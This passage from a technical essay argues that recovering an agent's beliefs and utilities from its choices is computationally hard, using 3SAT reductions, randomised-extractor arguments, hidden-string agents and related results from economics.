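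The entries that make a sure outcome as good as a bet hold because each utility equals the matching probability. The quadratic entries also hold:

- For *v*₁ and *v*₂, the first act is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the second 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.
- For *v*₃, the first act is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the second 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

In the entry for the clause, the bet on *e*₁ and *e*₃ and the bet on *e*₂ and *t*₁ each have probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The entry only requires the first bet to be at least as good as the second, so a tie satisfies it.

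The setting false, true, false makes the clause false. Here *k* = 1 and *q* = 1/9, so the second of the eight probabilities is 2/9 and the other seven are 1/9 each. Every entry in the first part of the list still holds. For example, both acts for *v*₂ are worth 6/81. But the entry for the clause fails, because the bet on *e*₁ and *e*₃ has probability 2/9 while the bet on *e*₂ and *t*₁ has probability 3/9.

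With one clause, trial and error is enough, because seven of the eight settings work. With more clauses, the entries interact. Three variables allow eight different clauses, each of which excludes a different setting, so the 31 entries for all eight clauses have no representation. If the observer removes the entry for "*v*₁ or *v*₂ or *v*₃", exactly one setting remains, with all three variables false, and all eight states then have probability 1/8. Removing any other clause entry also leaves exactly one setting. An observer who looked at only seven of the clauses would therefore find no contradiction.

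Asking the agent questions would remove the difficulty. An observer who knew that an agent had produced the list could offer the agent a choice between a bet on *e*ᵢ and a bet on *t*₁. The agent would strictly prefer the first if *v*ᵢ is true and would be indifferent if it is false, so *n* such questions would reveal the whole setting, which an observer with only the list has to work out.

### Similar theorems in economics

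The closest published result appears to be in Echenique's *Testing for separability is hard* (2014), which proves that deciding whether a list of purchases and prices is consistent with separable preferences is NP-complete. If purchases are divided into food and everything else, for example, a shopper's preferences are separable when their ranking of food bundles does not depend on what else they buy. Economists rely on this assumption whenever they analyse one kind of spending in isolation.

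His proof also starts from 3SAT, but it represents truth values differently. Each variable corresponds to two bundles whose ranking the purchases do not directly reveal, and the variable is true or false depending on which bundle the shopper prefers. Separability keeps this preference the same whatever other goods come with the bundles, so one variable can appear in many clauses. Each clause becomes a ring of purchases. If all three of its literals are false, the shopper must prefer each bundle in the ring to the next, and the last to the first, which is inconsistent.

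Echenique's proof needs only nine goods, however long the formula. An earlier proof by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock used more goods for longer formulas. Echenique considers a fixed number important because most economic studies involve only a few goods. The proof for expected utility has the same limitation as the earlier proof, because it needs a new state and a new outcome for each variable. It therefore does not show that a long list of choices is hard to decode if the list covers only, say, four states.

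The difference between linear and nonlinear conditions also matters in consumer studies. Additive separability means that total utility is the sum of separate utilities for each group of goods. Its conditions are linear, so *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) tests it directly. For the weaker kind of separability that Echenique studied, the paper checks only conditions that separable preferences must meet, so some data sets that pass may not be separable.

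Other theories of choice vary in how hard they are to test. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) reviews several results about agents who use more than one ranking. One, proved by Demuynck, is that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent chose by applying three or more rankings in sequence. Another is that a model of bias towards the status quo can be tested in polynomial time.

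These theorems also limit which axioms can exist. Economists like to replace "some utility function explains these data" with a condition they can check directly on the data. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025), which studies the exchange of houses among their owners, concludes that because one such problem is NP-complete, no condition checkable in polynomial time characterises the consistent data sets unless P = NP. By the same reasoning, no quickly checkable axiom works for every list of comparisons between acts unless P = NP, although Echenique and Saito found one for purchases of securities by risk-averse investors.

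### Ties, rounding and irrational numbers

The proof uses exact ties, but real choice data are rarely so clean. In an experiment that Polisson and colleagues analysed, with 50 choices per subject, hardly anyone's choices exactly fitted even the most permissive model of utility maximisation. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, therefore measure how far a data set is from expected utility, for example by how much the agent's beliefs would have to vary from one choice to the next. For a list of comparisons, computing such a distance exactly is at least as hard as testing consistency, because the list is consistent when the distance is zero.

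The problem remains NP-hard even if an observer accepts functions that get every comparison right only to within a small error δ, on a scale where outcomes 0 and 1 have utilities 0 and 1. The product (*x*ᵢ − *q*)(*x*ᵢ − 2*q*) then need not be zero, but its size is at most a small multiple of δ. The two factors differ by *q*, so at least one has size *q*/2 or more, and the other is at most a small multiple of δ/*q*. Each *x*ᵢ is therefore still close to *q* or 2*q*. A false clause falls short by about *q*, which is more than the errors can make up if δ is small compared with *q*². Since *q* is never much below 1/(2*n*), the allowed error can be as large as some fixed fraction of 1/*n*².

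The argument fails if the allowed error stays the same as the list grows. With 100 variables, *q* is between 1/205 and 1/105. An observer who tolerates errors of 0.01 cannot tell true from false, so this proof does not rule out a fast algorithm for such rough approximations.

Strict preferences can replace the ties. To force two acts to be nearly equal in value, the list includes a strict preference for each act with a tiny bonus over the other act without it. The bonus is the outcome 1 in an extra state *d*₁. To keep *d*₁ unlikely, the translation adds *M* extra states, including *d*₁. The agent thinks *d*₁ is less likely than any other extra state and prefers a bet on *t*₁ to a bet on all *M* together, so *d*₁ has a probability below *q*/*M*. If *M* is a large enough multiple of *n*, the bonus is small enough for the error argument to apply. The bets for the clauses get the same bonus.

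Rounding also matters for classifying the problem. Consider a smaller list with states *e*, *t*₁ and *t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ again each have probability *q* and *e* has probability *x*. As before, *u*(*b*) = *q* and *u*(*a*) = *x*. If "*a* on *e*, 0 elsewhere" is as good as "*b* on *t*₁ and *t*₂, 0 elsewhere", then *x*² = 2*q*². Combined with *x* + 2*q* = 1, this gives *q* = 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.293, and *x* ≈ 0.414. The list is consistent, but its only representation uses irrational numbers.

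The general problem is NP-hard, but the theorem does not place it in NP. The obvious proof of a yes answer is a table of probabilities and utilities written as fractions, and some consistent lists have no such table. Consistent lists that come from 3SAT formulas always have one, with denominators of at most 2*n* + 5, so the problem restricted to lists from 3SAT formulas is NP-complete.

### From a finite list to Savage's full preferences

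Every finite representation extends to a full set of preferences that satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates, so the hard lists are relevant to agents who obey those postulates. The extension is needed because the postulates apply to a ranking of all acts, and P6 requires states that can be divided without limit, whereas a list covers only a few acts over finitely many states.

The extension adds a detail that the original description left out, such as where a pointer stops. The pointer stops at a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and has no effect on anything the agent cares about. Each old state *s* becomes an interval of new states (*s*, *r*), one for each position of the pointer. A part of the interval of length ℓ has probability *P*(*s*) · ℓ. For example, if *e*₁ has probability 0.2, then "*e*₁ occurs and the pointer stops below one half" has probability 0.1. Savage counted every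 set of states as an event, so every set of pointer positions needs a length. Length can be extended to all of these sets if lengths only have to add up for finitely many pieces at a time.

The agent now ranks all functions from the new states to the outcomes by expected utility. The outcome of an act from the original list doesn't depend on the pointer, so the act's expected utility is the same as before and every entry on the list still holds.

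The postulates can be checked one by one:

- P1 holds because the agent ranks acts by a number.
- P2 holds because states in which two acts give the same outcome contribute equally to both expected utilities.
- P3 holds because an outcome has the same utility in every state.
- P4 holds because, for any prize worth having, the better of two bets is the one on the more probable event.
- P5 holds because the agent prefers 1 to 0.
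- P7 holds because an average cannot be lower than every number that went into it, or higher than all of them.

P6 is the postulate that needs the pointer. If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, the observer divides the pointer's range into *k* equal parts. Each part is an event with probability 1/*k*, whichever of the old states occurs. Changing an act's outcomes on one such event changes its expected utility by at most 1/*k* of the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. In the worked example that difference is 1, so if two acts differ by 0.01 in expected utility, no such change can reverse the preference when there are 101 parts.

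The reverse also holds. If an agent that satisfies Savage's seven postulates could have made the listed choices, with each listed state standing for an event, then Savage's theorem gives a probability function and a utility function for that agent. The probabilities of those events and the utilities of the listed outcomes form a representation of the list. Deciding whether a finite list of choices is compatible with the postulates is therefore exactly as hard as deciding whether it has a representation.

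*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends Savage's demand for a complete ranking on similar grounds, arguing that one can add hypothetical options without forcing the agent's original preferences to change. But a list does not determine how the agent ranks the added options. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), which builds a theory of choice from finite sets of states and outcomes, gives up uniqueness for this reason. The 24 entries for "*v*₁ or not *v*₂ or *v*₃" have seven representations, one for each setting that makes the clause true. Each extends to a different agent who satisfies Savage's postulates and agrees with every entry. Some of these agents consider *e*₁ twice as likely as *t*₁, and the others consider the two equally likely.

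## Why knowing that the preferences are consistent does not help

Deciding whether a list has a representation is NP-hard, but extraction could still be easy if the list is known to be consistent, because the observer then only has to find the two functions.

For some problems, a guarantee that a solution exists changes the kind of hardness that can be proved. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses two-player games. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore trivial and cannot be NP-complete. Finding one still appears to be hard, but the evidence comes from a separate theory of problems that always have solutions. If 3SAT could be translated into finding equilibria, then for any formula that cannot be made true, the equilibria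 of the resulting games would form a short, checkable proof that it cannot. Few researchers believe that all such formulas have short proofs.

Lists of choices are different because some have no representation. The hardness proof applies an extractor designed for consistent lists to lists that may be inconsistent.

### Running the extractor and checking its answer

Suppose someone has a fast randomised extractor. On any consistent list of *N* symbols, it returns a representation at least half the time, within a number of steps *T*(*N*) that grows polynomially. On inconsistent lists it may do anything. The following procedure then tests whether a 3SAT formula can be made true:

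1. Translate the formula into a list of choices.
2. Run the extractor on the list, and stop it after *T*(*N*) steps if it has not finished.
3. If it has returned a probability function and a utility function, use them to compute the expected utility of both acts in every entry.
4. Answer yes if every comparison comes out as listed, and no in every other case.

If some setting of the variables makes the formula true, the list is consistent. The extractor then returns a representation at least half the time, and when it does, the procedure outputs yes. If no setting works, the list has no representation, so whatever the extractor returns fails at least one comparison and the procedure always outputs no. Every step is fast. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the check in step 3 takes at most 176,610 multiplications.

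This meets the definition of RP, so 3SAT is in RP. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, RP equals NP. If RP and NP differ, no such extractor exists.

The procedure would fail without the check. Given the inconsistent list of comparisons for all eight clauses on three variables, an extractor might still return the functions for setting all three variables to false. These functions reproduce 30 of the 31 comparisons. An observer who took any output as a sign of consistency would wrongly conclude that the formula can be made true.

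The observer can also check the formula directly by setting *v*ᵢ to true if the extractor gives *e*ᵢ more than one and a half times the probability of *t*₁, and to false otherwise, then testing the clauses. This check uses only the probabilities, so finding the agent's beliefs alone is just as hard. Finding the utilities alone is just as hard too, because on the scale where outcome 0 has utility 0, the utility of *a*ᵢ is either equal to that of *b* or twice as large.

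### What the promise is worth

*The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi) introduced the idea of a promise while studying how hard it is to break codes. *On Promise Problems* (Goldreich, 2005), a survey of later work, distinguishes promises that are easy to verify, such as the promise that a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, from promises that are not. The promise that preferences are consistent is hard to verify.

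The procedure answers no if the extractor exceeds the time limit or its output fails the check. One of these must happen when the list is inconsistent, so the procedure answers correctly even when the promise is broken. Goldreich notes that in search problems the promise becomes important when there is no fast way to check a proposed solution.

Stronger promises may not help either. The observer might also know that the agent obeys all seven of Savage's postulates, and that some representation uses only fractions with denominators of at most 2*n* + 5. Every formula that can be made true gives a list that meets both conditions, so the procedure still works. Valiant and Vazirani proved that 3SAT remains hard for randomised algorithms even with a promise that at most one setting makes the formula true.

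A promise helps only if it excludes some of the lists that come from such formulas. For example, if the observer knew the agent's probabilities, finding the utilities would be a linear problem.

### The role of randomness

If a fast deterministic extractor always succeeds on consistent lists, one run is enough to decide whether a 3SAT formula is satisfiable. 3SAT is then in P, so P = NP.

For randomised extractors, the relevant class is RP, because the check ensures that the procedure never wrongly answers yes, however unreliable the extractor is. The larger class BPP is for fast randomised algorithms that may err in either direction up to a third of the time.

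A success rate below one half can also suffice, because the observer can run the extractor repeatedly with fresh coin flips and keep the first output that passes the check. If each run succeeds with probability one in a thousand, 693 runs give an even chance of at least one success. The number of runs needed stays polynomial in the length of the list as long as the success rate falls no faster than one over some polynomial in that length. Guessing a setting at random is much less effective, since with 100 variables it may succeed only once in about 10³⁰ attempts.

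The result also covers extractors that never return a wrong answer but whose running time varies. If such an extractor takes *T* steps on average, it finishes within 2*T* steps at least half the time, since otherwise the average would exceed *T*. The observer can therefore set the time limit at 2*T*.

The converse is also true for lists that have a representation in reasonably short fractions. If RP equalled NP, an observer could find the digits of a representation one at a time, asking at each step whether some representation begins with the digits chosen so far. Each question is in NP, so a fast randomised algorithm could answer it, and repeating the algorithm would make errors rare. For these lists, a fast randomised extractor exists exactly when RP = NP, so no assumption weaker than RP ≠ NP would rule one out.

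### How much error the proof allows

For a formula with *n* variables, the hardness proof still works if each comparison of expected utilities has an error δ of at most *c*/*n*², where *c* is a small enough constant, such as 1/1000.

To see why, let *q* be the probability that the extractor gives to *t*₁, and *x*ᵢ the probability that it gives to *e*ᵢ. The other four calibrating states have probabilities within δ of *q*, the utility of *b* is within δ of *q*, and the utility of *a*ᵢ is within δ of *x*ᵢ. In the entry that forces *x*ᵢ to be *q* or 2*q*, these errors add up to at most (1 + 3*x*ᵢ + 6*q* + 3δ) · δ. Because *e*ᵢ and the five calibrating states have a total probability of at most 1, this is below 5δ for small δ, and so

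|(*x*ᵢ − *q*)(*x*ᵢ − 2*q*)| ≤ 5δ.

Since the two factors differ by *q*, each *x*ᵢ is within 10δ/*q* of either *q* or 2*q*.

With exact values, a false clause leaves the first bet short by *q*. Errors in the three variables and the calibrating states can hide at most 30δ/*q* + 4δ of this, and the entry itself tolerates another δ. A false clause still breaks its entry if

*q* > 30δ/*q* + 5δ.

The quadratic bound also implies that no *x*ᵢ exceeds 2*q* + √(5δ). Since the probabilities add up to 1, *q* cannot be much below 1/(2*n* + 5), and the condition holds when δ = 1/(1000*n*²). With 100 variables, this δ is an error of one ten-millionth.

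The factor of 1000 could be improved, but the dependence on *n*² could not, at least for these lists. If the observer ignores the clauses and gives every *x*ᵢ the value 1.5*q*, halfway between true and false, every clause entry holds, whichever literals are negated. Only the quadratic entries fail, by *q*²/4, where *q* = 1/(1.5*n* + 5). With 100 variables, an observer who tolerates an error of 0.000011 can therefore write down acceptable functions without reading the formula. With a tolerance of 0.001, this works for every formula with eight or more variables.

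For a fixed tolerance, another translation might still show that extraction is hard, or a fast algorithm might exist. Arora (1998) points out that researchers have proved approximation hard for only some NP-hard problems, and that repeated failure to find such a proof is a reason to hope for an approximation algorithm.

The situation changes if the observer wants most comparisons exactly right and does not mind how badly the others fail. In a 3SAT formula, some setting of the variables always makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true. But Goldreich describes a theorem of Johan Håstad showing that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be made entirely true from formulas in which every setting makes fewer than 90% of the clauses true.

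This theorem also holds for lists of choices if a list may repeat entries, as an experimenter may repeat a question. Take a formula with *L* clauses. The list includes *L* copies of each entry about the calibrating states, about *b*, and about the ranking of outcomes 1 and 0. It also includes *L* copies of a new entry, in which the agent strictly prefers a bet on *t*₁ to getting 0 for certain. Each of the four entries about a variable appears once for every clause that contains the variable. With the *L* clause entries, the list has 25*L* entries.

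Suppose an extractor gets 99.6% of the comparisons right, so that at most 0.1*L* are wrong. It must then get every comparison with *L* copies right, because if one copy is wrong, they all are. A comparison about a variable has as many copies as there are clauses containing that variable, so there are at most as many false clauses as wrong comparisons. The setting therefore makes at least 90% of the clauses true. So unless RP = NP, no fast extractor can reproduce 99.6% of the comparisons on every consistent list, even if it only has to succeed half the time.

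Economists who study spending data measure error in another way. Echenique and colleagues allow a separate distortion of utility in each state for each choice. They count only distortions that vary between choices, because different subjective beliefs can account for one that is the same in every choice. A limit on errors in expected utility does not directly imply a limit on their measure.

### Worst cases and typical cases

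If RP and NP differ, every fast extractor fails on some consistent lists, but those lists might be rare. The result is also about how running time grows as lists get longer, so it implies nothing about lists of any particular length. Aaronson includes both points among the common criticisms of complexity theory.

Lists of choices that come from 3SAT formulas can be easy to solve. Suppose a program picks a random setting of 100 variables and draws 30,000 random clauses that this setting makes true. Of the eight ways three literals can be true or false, the program excludes only the one where all three are false, so each literal is true in four of the remaining seven. In the resulting list, the state for a true variable appears in the preferred bet about 514 times and in the other bet about 386 times, and for a false variable the numbers are reversed. An observer who counts these appearances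 will recover the whole setting more than 99% of the time.

With only 430 clauses, each variable appears about 13 times, and counting gives the wrong value for roughly three variables in ten. But ordinary 3SAT programs usually solve random formulas of this size quickly.

A claim about typical cases has to specify how the inputs arise. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* explains that such claims also need new definitions of "efficient algorithm", "translation between problems" and "complete problem". It adds that the link between deciding whether a solution exists and finding one becomes harder to establish.

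They also need a stronger assumption than RP ≠ NP, because nobody has ruled out that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Aaronson reports that almost all complexity theorists believe some NP problems are hard on average, and modern cryptography depends on their being right. For a few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, there are proofs that random inputs are as hard as the hardest ones. When he wrote, no one knew whether this was true of any NP-complete problem.

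Knowing that the preferences are consistent does not remove average-case hardness either. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, show that if some NP search problem is hard on average for inputs from a fast random generator, then there is also one that is hard on average when its generator produces only inputs that have solutions. Translating those inputs into 3SAT formulas, and the formulas into lists of choices, gives a fast generator of consistent lists. Extraction is hard on average for these lists because a representation of a list gives a satisfying setting of the formula's variables, which in turn gives a solution to the original problem.

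Nothing suggests that people's choices resemble the output of such a generator. The same doubt came up in a discussion of *IRL is hard*, a forum post about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's utility function from its behavior. The post describes an agent whose utility function depends on a single unknown bit and which acts in randomly generated episodes involving encrypted messages. If public-key cryptography is secure, a fast learner that watches polynomially many episodes does no better than one that ignores them.

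One commenter objected that computational complexity is a practical obstacle only when someone has designed the problem to be hard, as in cryptography. The commenter added that programs for solving logical formulas are useful even though the general problem is NP-hard. The post's author replied that a program that quickly solved every such formula would transform engineering and mathematics, so the hard cases must matter in practice. The author also cited a result of Impagliazzo and Levin that, if cryptography is possible, NP-complete problems are hard on average even for some nearly uniform distributions of inputs. This weakens the objection that hard inputs must be specially designed, but a nearly uniform distribution may still be very different from the choices of a real agent.

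## Agents whose choices are easy to compute but whose beliefs are hard to find

Extraction can also be intractable for an observer who holds the agent's program and can read its code.

### An agent with a hidden string

Suppose the states are the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Each string assigns true (1) or false (0) to the *n* variables of a logical formula, and exactly one string satisfies the formula. The agent is certain that this string is the true state, but its program contains only the formula, not the string. The two outcomes, 1 and 0, have utilities 1 and 0.

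An act's outcomes in all 2ⁿ states would take too long to write out, so the program accepts only acts described by a default outcome and a short list of exceptions. The exceptions are strings where the act gives the other outcome. To evaluate an act, the program checks whether any listed string satisfies the formula. If one does, the act is worth the exceptional outcome, and otherwise it is worth the default. Comparing two acts takes one quick test per listed string.

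In a small example with four variables, the hidden string is 1010.

| Act | Listed string that satisfies the formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on 0110 and 1010, 0 elsewhere | 1010 | 1 |
| 0 on 1010, 1 elsewhere | 1010 | 0 |
| 0 on 0001 and 0110, 1 elsewhere | none | 1 |

The agent strictly prefers the first act to the second and is indifferent between the first and the third.

Only one probability function fits these preferences. The agent prefers 1 for certain to 0 for certain, but considers a bet on any string other than the hidden one no better than 0 for certain. Every other string therefore has probability 0, so the hidden string has probability 1. As with lists, adding a pointer that stops at a random position extends the preferences to an agent who satisfies all seven of Savage's postulates.

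The preferences are consistent exactly when one string satisfies the formula. If no string did, all 2ⁿ strings would need probability 0, so the probabilities could not add up to 1. If two strings did, each would need probability 1. The case where no string satisfies the formula is very hard to detect from the agent's choices, because any set of comparisons that leaves out some string also fits an agent who is certain of that string. With 100 variables, a trillion comparisons between acts with a thousand exceptions each would show no contradiction.

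To find out what the agent believes, the observer has to solve the formula. Doing this by asking questions alone is impractical. Even if each list could contain a million strings, one comparison would test at most two million of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so the worst case would take more than 10²³ questions. This limit requires no unproved assumption. The assumption that RP and NP differ is needed because the observer can also read the formula and might have a better method than trying strings one by one.

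### Leaving exactly one solution

Most formulas that have a solution have more than one, and the construction does not work for them. The agent could treat all the solutions as equally likely, but then its choices would be hard to compute. Suppose it must choose between a bet on one known solution and a bet that the true state is any other string. The first bet is better if there are no other solutions, the two are equally good if there is one other, and the second is better if there are more. Deciding whether a formula has a second solution is NP-complete.

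Valiant and Vazirani's *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986) proves that testing whether a formula has a solution is still hard when the formula is known to have at most one. A fast algorithm for this problem would imply that RP equals NP.

Their proof uses random hashing to remove solutions until only one is left. Each step picks a random subset of the variables, including each with probability one half, and flips a coin to decide whether the number of true variables in the subset must be odd or even. Each solution meets this requirement with probability one half, independently of any other single solution.

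The four-variable formula used earlier to introduce 3SAT shows how this works:

(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or *z* or *w*) and (not *y* or not *z* or not *w*)

It has ten solutions. Requiring an odd number of *x*, *y* and *w* to be true leaves five of them. Also requiring an odd number of *y* and *z* to be true leaves three, and then adding the same requirement for *x* and *w* leaves one. In that solution *x* and *z* are true and *y* and *w* are false, which is the string 1010 in the table.

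In general, the number of solutions, *N*, is unknown. After *k* random requirements, each solution survives with probability *p* = 2⁻ᵏ, and any two both survive with probability *p*². A given solution therefore survives alone with probability at least *p* − (*N* − 1)*p*². Adding this up over all *N* solutions, the probability that exactly one survives is at least

*Np*(1 − (*N* − 1)*p*) ≥ *Np*(1 − *Np*).

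For some *k* between 1 and *n* + 1, *Np* lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so the probability is at least 3/16. The observer does not know which *k* but can try them all.

The requirements must also fit into a short formula. A requirement on *m* variables takes 2ᵐ⁻¹ clauses if it uses only those variables. Adding variables that record whether the running count is odd or even reduces this to about four clauses per variable. The original variables determine the added ones, so the number of solutions stays the same.

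Suppose a fast randomised extractor finds the hidden string at least half the time for every program of this kind whose formula has exactly one solution. To test an ordinary 3SAT formula, the observer makes one reduced formula for each *k*, writes an agent program for each reduced formula, and runs the extractor on each program. As with lists, the observer sets a time limit and checks every answer, here by testing the string against the original formula. If that formula has no solution, no string passes. If it has a solution, each round of *n* + 1 attempts succeeds with probability at least 3/16 × 1/2 = 3/32, so eight rounds succeed more than half the time. 3SAT would then be in RP, so RP would equal NP.

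If an observer picks a single *k* at random, the probability that exactly one solution remains is still at least a constant divided by *n*. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, ask whether another procedure could raise this probability. The answer matters little for extraction, because repeating the original procedure a polynomial number of times is enough.

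A fast deterministic extractor for fixed lists would imply that P = NP. One for hidden strings would imply only that RP = NP, because the proof uses coin flips to remove solutions. This gap may well be hard to close. In *NP Might Not Be As Easy As Detecting Unique Solutions*, Beigel, Buhrman and Fortnow construct an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in one step. With this oracle, a fast algorithm solves every formula that has at most one solution, yet P and NP still differ. Many standard proof methods still work when every algorithm can use the same oracle, so these methods cannot derive the hardness of finding hidden strings from P ≠ NP alone.

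Checking that the program's preferences are consistent is also hard. Valiant and Vazirani showed, using randomised translations, that deciding whether a formula has exactly one solution is at least as hard as every problem in the class Dᵖ. One problem in this class is deciding, given two formulas, whether the first has a solution and the second has none.

The result is also relevant to cryptography, which depends on problems whose solutions are unique but hard to find. Factoring is the familiar candidate. Consider an agent who is certain that the true state is the smaller prime factor of 8,633. To value a bet on 53, 71 and 89, the agent's program divides 8,633 by each number. Since 8,633 = 89 × 97, the bet is worth 1. The program would still run almost instantly for the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. Anyone who can multiply two large primes can write such a program, but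 working out the agent's belief from the program requires factoring the product. This version of the result depends on the separate assumption that factoring is hard, since few researchers expect factoring to be NP-complete.

### What counts as finding the belief

An observer who accepts code as a description of the agent's probability function has the agent's belief from the start. A few lines of code compute the agent's probability for any given string by returning 1 if the string satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Together with the two utilities, this code reproduces every choice the program makes.

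Most uses of a belief require more than the probabilities of single strings. For example, the probability that the first bit is 1 is a sum over half of all the strings. For a hidden-string agent, this probability is 1 if the hidden string begins with 1 and 0 otherwise, so computing the same probability for every bit reveals the whole string. Unless RP = NP, no fast method can compute these probabilities for every hidden-string agent. Approximating them is just as hard, because any estimate with an error below one half determines the bit. Sampling from the belief is also hard, since the only possible sample is the hidden string.

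Other beliefs are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies a decision-maker who receives a signal and knows the random process that produced it, but is not given the probability of the signal in each state. For instance, an investor may understand the bookkeeping, reporting choices and audit behind a company's disclosure without knowing how likely that disclosure was. The states, actions, utilities and prior probabilities are fixed, so only the process and the signal vary.

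Liu proves that a fast algorithm can always choose the best action only if one action is best in every state, in which case the signal does not matter. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of an algorithm's possible coin-flip sequences lead it to answer yes. The proof turns a logical formula into a signal that moves the decision-maker's belief past the point where the best action changes exactly when more than half of the settings of the formula's variables make it true.

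Accepting a good action instead of the best one doesn't help if the guarantee must hold after every signal. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action gives a utility of 10 in its own state and 6 in the other. Always taking the same action guarantees 60% of the highest possible utility. By Liu's second theorem, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 60% unless P = NP. If the number of possible signals has a known polynomial bound and the algorithm may occasionally fail, random sampling can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible utility.

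Unlike Liu's decision-maker, the hidden-string agent never has to consider a bet that its program cannot evaluate quickly. A bet that the first bit is 1 is easy to describe, but it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ exceptions, too many for the program to take as input. If the program did take such bets and ranked them quickly and correctly, *n* questions would reveal the hidden string. The example therefore covers only acts with short lists of exceptions, and does not describe an agent that chooses quickly among all easily described acts while its beliefs remain hard to find.

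Whether the agent believes anything about the first bit depends on what beliefs are. Lopez-Wild distinguishes behaviourists, who treat probabilities and utilities as summaries of preferences, from mentalists, who treat them as real features of a mind. For a behaviourist, the agent does have a belief about the first bit, because the only probability function that fits its choices gives that bit a definite value. A mentalist could object that the program has never worked out this value and cannot act on it.

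*Order dependence in preference elicitation* (MacIver, 2014) considers a person offered two choices. The first is between $100 for certain and $200 if a set of 1,000 formulas has a common solution. Solving the formulas is not worth an extra $100, so the person takes the $100. In the second choice, the $200 depends on whether one particular assignment of values to the variables satisfies all the formulas, and checking this is just about worth the effort. If the assignment works and the first choice is offered again, the person now knows that a solution exists and takes the $200. The person's answer to the first choice therefore depends on the order of the questions.

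In MacIver (2018), *NP-hardness in preference elicitation*, the same effect produces a cycle. Option 1 is a certain reward, option 2 pays more if a given setting satisfies a formula, and option 3 pays still more if the formula has any solution. Suppose the setting satisfies the formula, and the agent has time to check a setting but not to solve the formula. It prefers 3 to 2, since 3 pays more whenever 2 pays anything. It prefers 2 to 1 after checking, and 1 to 3 when offered only those two. These preferences violate P1 and have no representation. The agent's information changes between choices, so these could be seen as the preferences of an agent at different times. But MacIver's point is that an agent with limited time to think can have consistent preferences in advance only by solving hard problems or giving up easy gains.

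### Choosing without calculating expected utility

An agent can often choose between two options without knowing the expected utility of either. A person deciding whether to buy a sandwich considers its price and taste, but the expected utility of buying it also depends on everything else the person cares about, possibly including a distant election or life elsewhere in the galaxy. To assign that utility a number, the person would have to compare the resulting world with two reference points, which may differ from it in all these respects. To choose, the person needs only the difference in expected utility between buying and not buying. Whatever is the same either way cancels out, so an observer predicting the purchase can ignore it too.

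Choosing locally is compatible with expected utility, but that does not make the full utility function any easier to find. The person is estimating a difference in expected utility, and needs only enough precision to know which option is better. A better unit would help, such as a year of healthy life in place of an arbitrary pair of reference worlds, but its value may also be uncertain. Someone may not know how much a 51st year of life is worth compared with a 1,001st, and may change their mind after more thought.

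Bossaerts and colleagues go further and doubt that real decision-makers can obey Savage's postulates. They argue that many economic decisions resemble the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so maximising subjective expected utility is often intractable. They add that updating beliefs by the rules of probability can also be intractable, and that for many problems a good approximation is as hard to compute as the exact answer.

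Their argument against the "as if" defence is sound for the problem of ranking acts, but an agent's beliefs may still be hard to compute even if it ranks acts quickly. The hidden-string agent is an example. Its choices always match an expected-utility formula with 2ⁿ terms, yet it never adds up the terms or finds the one string that matters. Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who holds that a rational agent need not calculate anything, as long as a third party who knows its preferences could represent them with probabilities and utilities. Such a representation exists for the hidden-string agent, but a third party may have no fast way to write it down in a usable form.

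A finite record of choices gives only limited evidence that an agent has solved an intractable problem. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, cites a 2011 result by Echenique and co-authors that if any preferences explain a finite set of a consumer's purchases, then some tractable preferences do too.

Bossaerts and colleagues also criticise Savage's framework as a guide to learning. In their example, a knapsack problem with ten items, the decision-maker bets on which items belong to the best combination. The uncertainty is purely computational, since the answer follows from the items' values and weights. The decision-maker tries random combinations and adjusts the probabilities after each try. Only 82 combinations fill the available capacity, so checking them all takes 82 steps. The paper says that random search has about a 5% chance of finding the best one in 30 tries and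 needs about 400 tries for a 95% chance. If each try has a 1 in 82 chance of success, as the paper assumes, the correct figures are about 31% and 245 tries. Checking every combination is still better, but this counts against random search more than against Savage, whose postulates do not prescribe how an agent should look for an answer.

Camara asks which utility functions remain possible if an agent's choices are both rational and fast. A rational agent here maximises the expected value of a continuous utility function. The agent chooses among bundles of random quantities with known probabilities, such as the incomes from many assets. It may have to choose between any two bundles, or from a menu that offers a separate choice for each quantity. With two options for each of 100 assets, such a menu contains 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Running time is measured against the length of the menu's description.

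Suppose first that the quantities are interchangeable, as income from one asset is with income from another. Camara proves that maximising expected utility is then NP-hard unless utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each quantity. An agent with such a utility function can decide about each quantity without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This restriction is severe because, for example, an investor who cares only about total income satisfies it only if indifferent to risk.

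Choices can be hard to compute when the utility of one item depends on the others. Suppose a person loading a lorry wants the total weight of the crates to be as close as possible to ten tonnes. Whether to load any one crate depends on which others are loaded, and deciding whether some set of crates weighs exactly ten tonnes is NP-complete. If each crate added a fixed amount of utility, the person could decide about each one separately.

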